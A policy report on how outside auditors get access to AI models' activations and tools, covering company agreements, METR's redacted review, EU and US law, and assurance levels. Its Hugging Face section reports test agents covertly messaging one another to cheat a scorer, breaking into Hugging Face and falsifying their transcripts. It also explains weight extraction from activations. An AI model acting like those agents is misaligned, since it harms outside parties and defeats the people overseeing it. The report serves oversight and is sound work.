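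A remote service lets auditors inspect and steer a model while its weights stay on the developer's machines. The auditor sends some text and names a layer, and the service runs the model on the text and returns the activations at that layer. To steer the model, the auditor also sends a direction and a strength, and the service adds the direction, scaled by that strength, to the activations during the run.

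The amount of activation data is manageable for some tasks but not others. An activation of 2,048 numbers, the width of Qwen3-30B-A3B, takes about 4 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A hundred transcripts of 2,000 tokens each would take about 0.8 gigabytes for one layer. Goyal and colleagues trained good lie detectors on that many transcripts. Training a dictionary on 1.5 billion tokens would require about 6 terabytes for one layer, and more for a wider model.

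Outsiders can also work out some of a model's weights from its activations, because a token's score is the final activation multiplied by fixed weights. Suppose a model has a width of 2, and the service returns both the final activations and the scores. If a token scores 2 on the activation (1, 1) and 4 on (1, −1), its two weights add up to 2, and the first is 4 more than the second, so they are 3 and −1. For a width of 2,048, the same calculation requires 2,048 independent activations, which one long document could supply. An outsider who receives the inputs and outputs of an MLP block can also train a transcoder to imitate it.

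A developer can reduce this risk by vetting users, limiting the number of requests, and refusing to return the final layer or both the input and output of the same block. Those limits would rule out some audits, including any that need attribution graphs, but would matter much less for a probe at a single middle layer.

### Sending code to the activations

A secure computing environment avoids most of the data transfer. The developer loads the model onto machines it controls, and the auditor submits code that trains a probe or a dictionary on them. The raw activations stay on those machines, and the auditor receives only results, such as a probe's error rate or a list of passages that activate a feature. The National Deep Inference Fabric already runs outsiders' experiments in a similar way, but only on open-weight models.

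Someone has to check the results before the auditor receives them, because the auditor's code could hide weights or activations in its output. If the developer checks them, it sees the auditor's findings first and may also see the test prompts. An independent host could check the output instead, but the developer would have to trust that host with its weights.

### Working inside the company

An embedded evaluator can examine training records, monitoring systems and internal documents, and talk to the staff who built them, none of which is possible through an interface to a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access. Until recently, external testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company's own staff may have been using the model for months, and a misaligned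 model could already have done damage, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on how well a company monitors its models, which testers can't assess from the model alone.

| Route | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can run | What the auditor can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote service | Activations at the layers the developer opens | Probes, existing dictionaries and, if allowed, steering | Whatever the user agreement allows; other users of the service can repeat the test |
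| Secure environment | Results, with raw activations kept inside | The auditor's own code, including code that trains dictionaries | Results that pass a check on the way out |
| Work inside the company | Models, records, documents and staff, as agreed | The company's tools, and sometimes the auditor's own | Findings, after the company has reviewed them for confidential information |

A developer can combine these routes. For example, OpenAI's protocols for its new partners include "a secure, on-site environment". But an auditor working inside a company may have permission to read transcripts and still lack access to the activations needed to run a probe.

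### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

A year earlier, outside testers had less freedom to publish. According to contract extracts that OpenAI included in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers needed its written approval before publishing, and anything they produced by using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. Some testers could read models' raw reasoning, but OpenAI did not mention access to activations.

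In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and have similar access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. That access might include interpretability tools, but the article doesn't mention them or activations.

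Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information that Anthropic decides belongs in sensitive categories the two agreed on beforehand. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. On 16 November, the company described its first agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These agreements are narrower than what Altman promised and differ by partner.

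Apollo Research has the largest team with a stated size. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests or internal use reveal such behaviour, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what the team will get: selected models, including unreleased ones, checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), training data, monitoring systems, and tools for running its own tests. The list doesn't include activations. A checkpoint contains everything needed to compute them, but OpenAI may let Apollo do no more than send it text.

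Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for its six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and can read raw reasoning, many past transcripts and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. They can also use some of their own tools on these models, but the terms don't mention activations, so the tools may have to work on text alone. Transluce can ask for more access during the review, and it will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

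METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. It will sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. In a similar exercise that METR reported in October, two researchers found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they began. OpenAI has since started to monitor all such runs for its most capable models. This useful finding didn't require access to activations, and no published dictionary could have produced it.

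Only Goodfire's agreement clearly covers interpretability. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform "to analyze model internals" to monitor and debug training runs. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements, but Goodfire will publish some as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also notes a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

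| Evaluator and company | Activations or interpretability tools in the published terms | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Not mentioned; internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Not mentioned; checkpoints and tools for testing | Apollo, but OpenAI may request redactions, including of evidence |
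| Transluce at OpenAI | Not mentioned; raw reasoning and some of Transluce's own tools | Transluce, but OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| METR at OpenAI | Not mentioned; checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | METR, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Yes, analysis of model internals | Goodfire will publish some findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI |

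The rules on conversations with OpenAI staff may limit Apollo as much as the redactions do. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it affects the conclusions. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

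The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter more for Transluce. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its testers, the public won't learn this from the published report. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on it. Transluce can also take disputes over access and redactions to that committee.

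### METR's redacted report

The fullest test of embedded evaluation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

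METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main calculation, from an index that combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

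Readers can examine those numbers, but much of the evidence that persuaded METR is hidden from them. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers move faster. METR remained free to publish its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR puts it (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

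The public still learned something from METR's access that it would not otherwise have known. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

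In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low in mid-July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

How much a company redacts doesn't depend only on its formal powers. Two weeks earlier, METR had published a lighter review based only on Anthropic's internal report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's summary of the pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, states that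 none of the companies redacted anything important to the conclusions beyond what the report points out. The November report, by contrast, dealt with how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, which is about the most commercially sensitive question an evaluator could ask.

An interpretability audit would probably fall between those cases. An auditor could report that a feature for concealing mistakes fired on 3% of transcripts without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. But a sceptical reader would also want the feature's layer, the text used to train the dictionary, and examples of what makes the feature fire. Anthropic might consider all of these confidential.

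### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. Their findings appear in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

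The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some of their tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store, and they used it to look for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

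The researchers originally had two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, for six days in total, after they raised questions about how it had assembled the data and noted gaps in it. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 transcripts, including raw reasoning. To read every transcript during those visits, each researcher would have needed to finish about 72 long ones a day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

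All of this evidence was text, and some of it was false. The agents had worked out how to show one command in their transcripts while running another, and Wijk and colleagues found small-scale tampering of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Activations could in principle provide a second record, since an agent that swaps commands presumably represents the real one somewhere in its activations. But the company would have had to save the activations at the time, or run the same model again on an accurate copy of the text.

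OpenAI agreed to seven specific questions and limited the outside inquiry to events from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers spent nearly all their time on the last week of that period. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its plans to fix the problems. The researchers didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication and didn't check its claims. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts OpenAI's report at 37 pages and the outside one at 91.

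OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, although their private report had more than 100, and they paraphrased the rest. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Interpretability audits may face similar limits, because a company that treats its models' reasoning as intellectual property may well treat descriptions of their activations the same way.

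### Critics and companies

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. He published this the month before METR's employee-like access began. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

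Wijk and colleagues at METR acknowledge a related pressure. They write that, while drafting, they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell what a less dependent investigator would have written. METR takes no payment for such work, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use during the Hugging Face investigation, which would be hard to replace if companies withdrew it.

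Another critic, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Interviews help outsiders find their blind spots, she says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the groups can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. If Apollo is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would discourage anyone with a complaint. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

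Auditors' access currently depends on what each company chooses to offer. A reader's comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blames OpenAI, not the researchers, for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wants investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and wants the law to require this if companies won't agree to it.

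The companies cite security and commercial confidentiality. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or reveal trade secrets, such as how it trains its models and how much computing power it uses. Letting a few evaluators see this information and report their conclusions is meant to give the public some of the benefit without those risks. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's November report harder to check. But he argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster, which Anthropic believes would be dangerous.

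Attackers can target evaluators too. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key in March and run up charges on publicly available models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its precautions, which include six levels of confidentiality and code names for unreleased models, which only the researchers directly involved may discuss.

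These incidents are a good reason not to send a closed model's weights or dictionaries to a small non-profit, but a weaker reason to refuse on-site access, where evaluators use the company's equipment and the data never leaves. They also don't explain why Apollo can't talk freely to staff. The competitive argument is mostly about what evaluators publish, so companies could still show them more in private.

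OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles also give it time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. That is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but a long delay could leave people using a model without knowing about the findings.

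Criticism of METR's independence matters more when the company has redacted the evidence. If anyone could rerun an evaluator's analysis, its social ties would hardly matter, because others would catch a biased result. After Anthropic's redactions, readers of the November report can judge it by little except METR's reputation and the fact that its conclusions weren't especially flattering to Anthropic.

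### Embedded access and published tools

Published tools and private access have nearly opposite strengths. Outsiders could correct one another's claims about Gemma Scope, but they were studying Gemma rather than the closed models that matter most. METR saw evidence about those closed models, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its analysis.

Embedded evaluators don't automatically check one another. OpenAI's four partners mostly have different assignments. Apollo and METR will both look for misaligned behaviour, so their results may partly overlap, but nobody has asked them to answer the same question from the same evidence. Asking them to would be a fairly easy improvement. If two evaluators with different funders and methods reached the same conclusion from the same private data, readers would have more reason to trust it, even if most of the evidence were redacted.

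Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, makes a similar point about consistency. EconoTimes reports that she thinks evaluators need expertise suited to the systems they assess, inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and reproducing a test may require a model's weights. Open-weight models could help make methods more consistent. An auditor could use published tools to develop an inspection procedure on Gemma and report how often the procedure finds planted flaws. Other researchers could then test the procedure before the auditor ran the same code on a closed model inside the company. They couldn't check the result for the closed model, and the procedure might work less well on it, but they would know what the auditor had done and how reliable the procedure was on Gemma.

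Redacted evidence could also become easier to check over time. In one of the contract extracts that OpenAI published in 2025, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. If redactions expired similarly, METR could eventually publish the evidence behind its November report, and outsiders could judge whether it had read that evidence correctly. Anthropic might still call much of it a trade secret, and the models would be long out of date. But evaluators would know from the start that others would one day check their work.

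## Does any law or standard require it?

Evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies invited them. A law could instead require developers to publish their interpretability tools or give them to auditors. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's main law on frontier AI requires publication. The EU comes closer to requiring developers to give auditors the tools. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand access to a closed model's internals, and perhaps to the developer's tools.

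### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets it evaluate a model when it lacks the information to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or when it is investigating an EU-wide risk. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give its reasons and a deadline, and a developer that fails to provide access faces a fine.

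"Tools" here seems to mean ways of getting access to the model, and Article 92 mentions neither activations nor interpretability. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the detailed rules. It lists access to weights, access to the hosting infrastructure, and access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It doesn't mention activations either, but they are the most obvious part of a model's state while it runs. With this access, an evaluator could run a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations, or modify them to steer the model.

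The regulation may also cover the developer's own tools. Each decision has to specify the "technical means, tools, components" that the developer must provide, and access may include everything the developer's employees have. If Anthropic's staff can run a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on a Claude model, the Commission could plausibly ask to run it too. Anthropic might reply that Article 92 covers access only to the Claude model and that an NLA is a separate model. A court might then have to decide.

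The Commission can also make a developer switch off logging that would record the evaluation, so that the developer can't see which layers or prompts the evaluators chose. It can set a minimum speed for the service, which matters to evaluators who need activations on billions of tokens.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work, but it has to consider their ties to developers, including any contracts with them in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all have recent agreements with OpenAI. Such agreements don't automatically disqualify them, but the experts with the most experience may be the hardest to appoint. Experts must also keep what they see confidential, so if the Commission obtained a dictionary for a closed model, other researchers still couldn't use it.

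The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not enforce them by requesting information, demanding access or recalling models until August 2026. Officials can use these powers case by case, so a developer has to give access under Article 92 only if it receives a request.

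### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, creates a more regular duty. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among its signatories, but not Alibaba.

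The Code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its chairs expected it to cover about 5 to 15 developers. The chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, treats outside evaluators differently before and after a model's release.

Independent external evaluators must normally test the model before release, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer looked for qualified evaluators early and found none. The developer must give evaluators adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients and raw output scores. Evaluators should also get relevant training data, which was at least as useful as interpretability tools in the hidden-objective game. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

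After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning. The requirement doesn't list activations. These evaluators have a clearer right to publish than the evaluators most likely to see inside a model, because the developer can't normally delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

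The chapter doesn't name SAEs or any other interpretability tool, but an evaluator could use it to argue for access to them. It requires evaluations to be at least "state-of-the-art" and to minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers. Anthropic has used NLAs to look for signs that Claude recognises a test without mentioning it. If that becomes part of the state of the art, outside evaluators held to the same standard will need similar tools.

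The developer initially decides what access is appropriate, but it must tell the AI Office what access it gave its own evaluation teams and what it gave outsiders. An official who saw that only the internal team had access to the model's activations could ask why and follow up with a request under Article 92.

The chapter doesn't require developers to publish their tools. It lists "offering tools for other actors to use" as one example of a safety measure, so a developer could count a release towards compliance or choose other measures instead. Even the reports on a model's risks reach the public only as summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce those risks.

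### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and state how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

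An earlier draft of the law would have required annual third-party audits, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law omits it. The audits would have assessed whether developers followed their own safety protocols, which an auditor can often do without examining a model's internals.

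SB 53 could still matter to interpretability because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knowingly overstated what its tools had ruled out could face a penalty, though the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. The law also requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years, which would at least preserve the evidence for a later investigation.

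The law gives outside investigators no right of access. Goyal and colleagues point out that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger SB 53's duty to report incidents, because the law defines incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. They add that the three outside researchers who studied the break-in could not query the main model involved.

Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that the lack of deeper access could undermine the aims of SB 53, the EU's rules and New York's RAISE Act, which covers similar risks. If a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, evaluators who see only text may be unable to verify a developer's safety claims. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from a right to deeper access, but Anthropic's own results with NLAs support Apollo's concern.

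### Proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill. The July version, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), included independent audits, set stricter duties for larger developers, and aimed to replace state rules with one national standard. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

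By 4 December, Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which she originally cosponsored, and two other proposals had appeared. None of the three is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

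Of these, a licensing system like MONITOR's might do the most to secure access to model internals, because a regulator that can refuse approval is well placed to ask for activations first. An evaluator placed inside a company may still see only text, unless the law defines access more precisely than most of the terms OpenAI has published for its assessors.

The White House may act before Congress does. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But hiring an auditor doesn't determine what the auditor may see.

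### When does an audit need white-box access?

Brundage and colleagues propose the most detailed standard so far for matching access to an audit's purpose. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit's conclusions. The dates and costs below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length of audit | Access to models | Cost | Feasible |
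|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, plus written reasoning and output scores | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box, plus samples of logs and training data | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box, for all the company's models | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus checks on hardware and tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

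White-box access begins at AAL-3 because this is the first level designed to detect most deliberate concealment. An AAL-2 auditor gathers direct evidence but assumes that the records it samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it. An AAL-3 auditor doesn't make those assumptions, so it must be able to examine any system and verify every important safety claim directly. Its work would include "comprehensive interpretability research" on the company's models.

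Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend AAL-3 for routine use. They propose AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Several of them work for evaluators that would gain business from such a system, which makes their restraint about AAL-3 more credible.

The AAL framework calls for auditors to have adequate tools, but its examples are tools for inspecting logs and company records. It doesn't propose that developers hand over their dictionaries. An AAL-3 auditor might need those dictionaries, because building a full suite of tools for a large production model would probably cost several times the auditor's annual budget.

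### Which duty would outlast today's methods?

Suppose that in July 2024, when Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, lawmakers had required developers to publish sparse autoencoders for their most advanced models. Anyone could have checked whether developers complied. But by now developers would have published several expensive sets of sparse autoencoders that outsiders couldn't run on closed models, and researchers would have moved on to other methods.

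A general duty to publish "interpretability tools" would have lasted longer but created worse problems. It would have covered NLAs, which are built from copies of the model, and discouraged developers from building good tools, since a company can avoid publishing a tool by not building it.

A duty to provide tools to accredited auditors would avoid most of the commercial risk. If lawmakers had defined the tools as whatever the developer uses to study its own models, the duty would have covered new methods as they appeared, from SAEs in 2024 to attribution graphs in 2025 and NLAs in 2026. Someone would have to accredit the auditors, and Brundage and colleagues propose both an accreditation programme and a body to oversee it. Developers would also have to provide activations, without which the tools are of little use. Auditors would still depend on the developer's choice of layers and training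 text, and a developer that built no tools would have no duty to provide any.

A duty only to answer auditors' questions is the least burdensome option and isn't tied to any one method, so an auditor could ask about SAE features one year and neurons the next. But the answers are hard to check. In Goyal and colleagues' test with swapped responses, the model's predictions alone didn't expose the cheating. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. That would discourage refusals, but auditors may be unable to tell a false answer from a true one.

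The EU's power to "inspect and modify the system state" is the best wording so far for a rule that is meant to last and to allow some independent checking. It names no tool, so it would cover probes, SAEs, NLAs and direct study of neurons, and probably most methods not yet invented. The Code's list of activations, gradients and output scores is more specific, but these are basic quantities in any neural network of the current kind, and the list also allows for "other technical details".

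Audits need different levels of access, so a fixed level would work less well than one that varies. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rule-makers consider access, data and computing power together, because an auditor can sometimes make up for a shortage of one with more of another. The EU regulation allows for this by requiring that access suit the evaluation's objectives.

That flexibility means officials have to know what to ask for, including which layers to examine and how much data to request. In July 2025, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter recommended expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also warned that the AI Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following frontier research.
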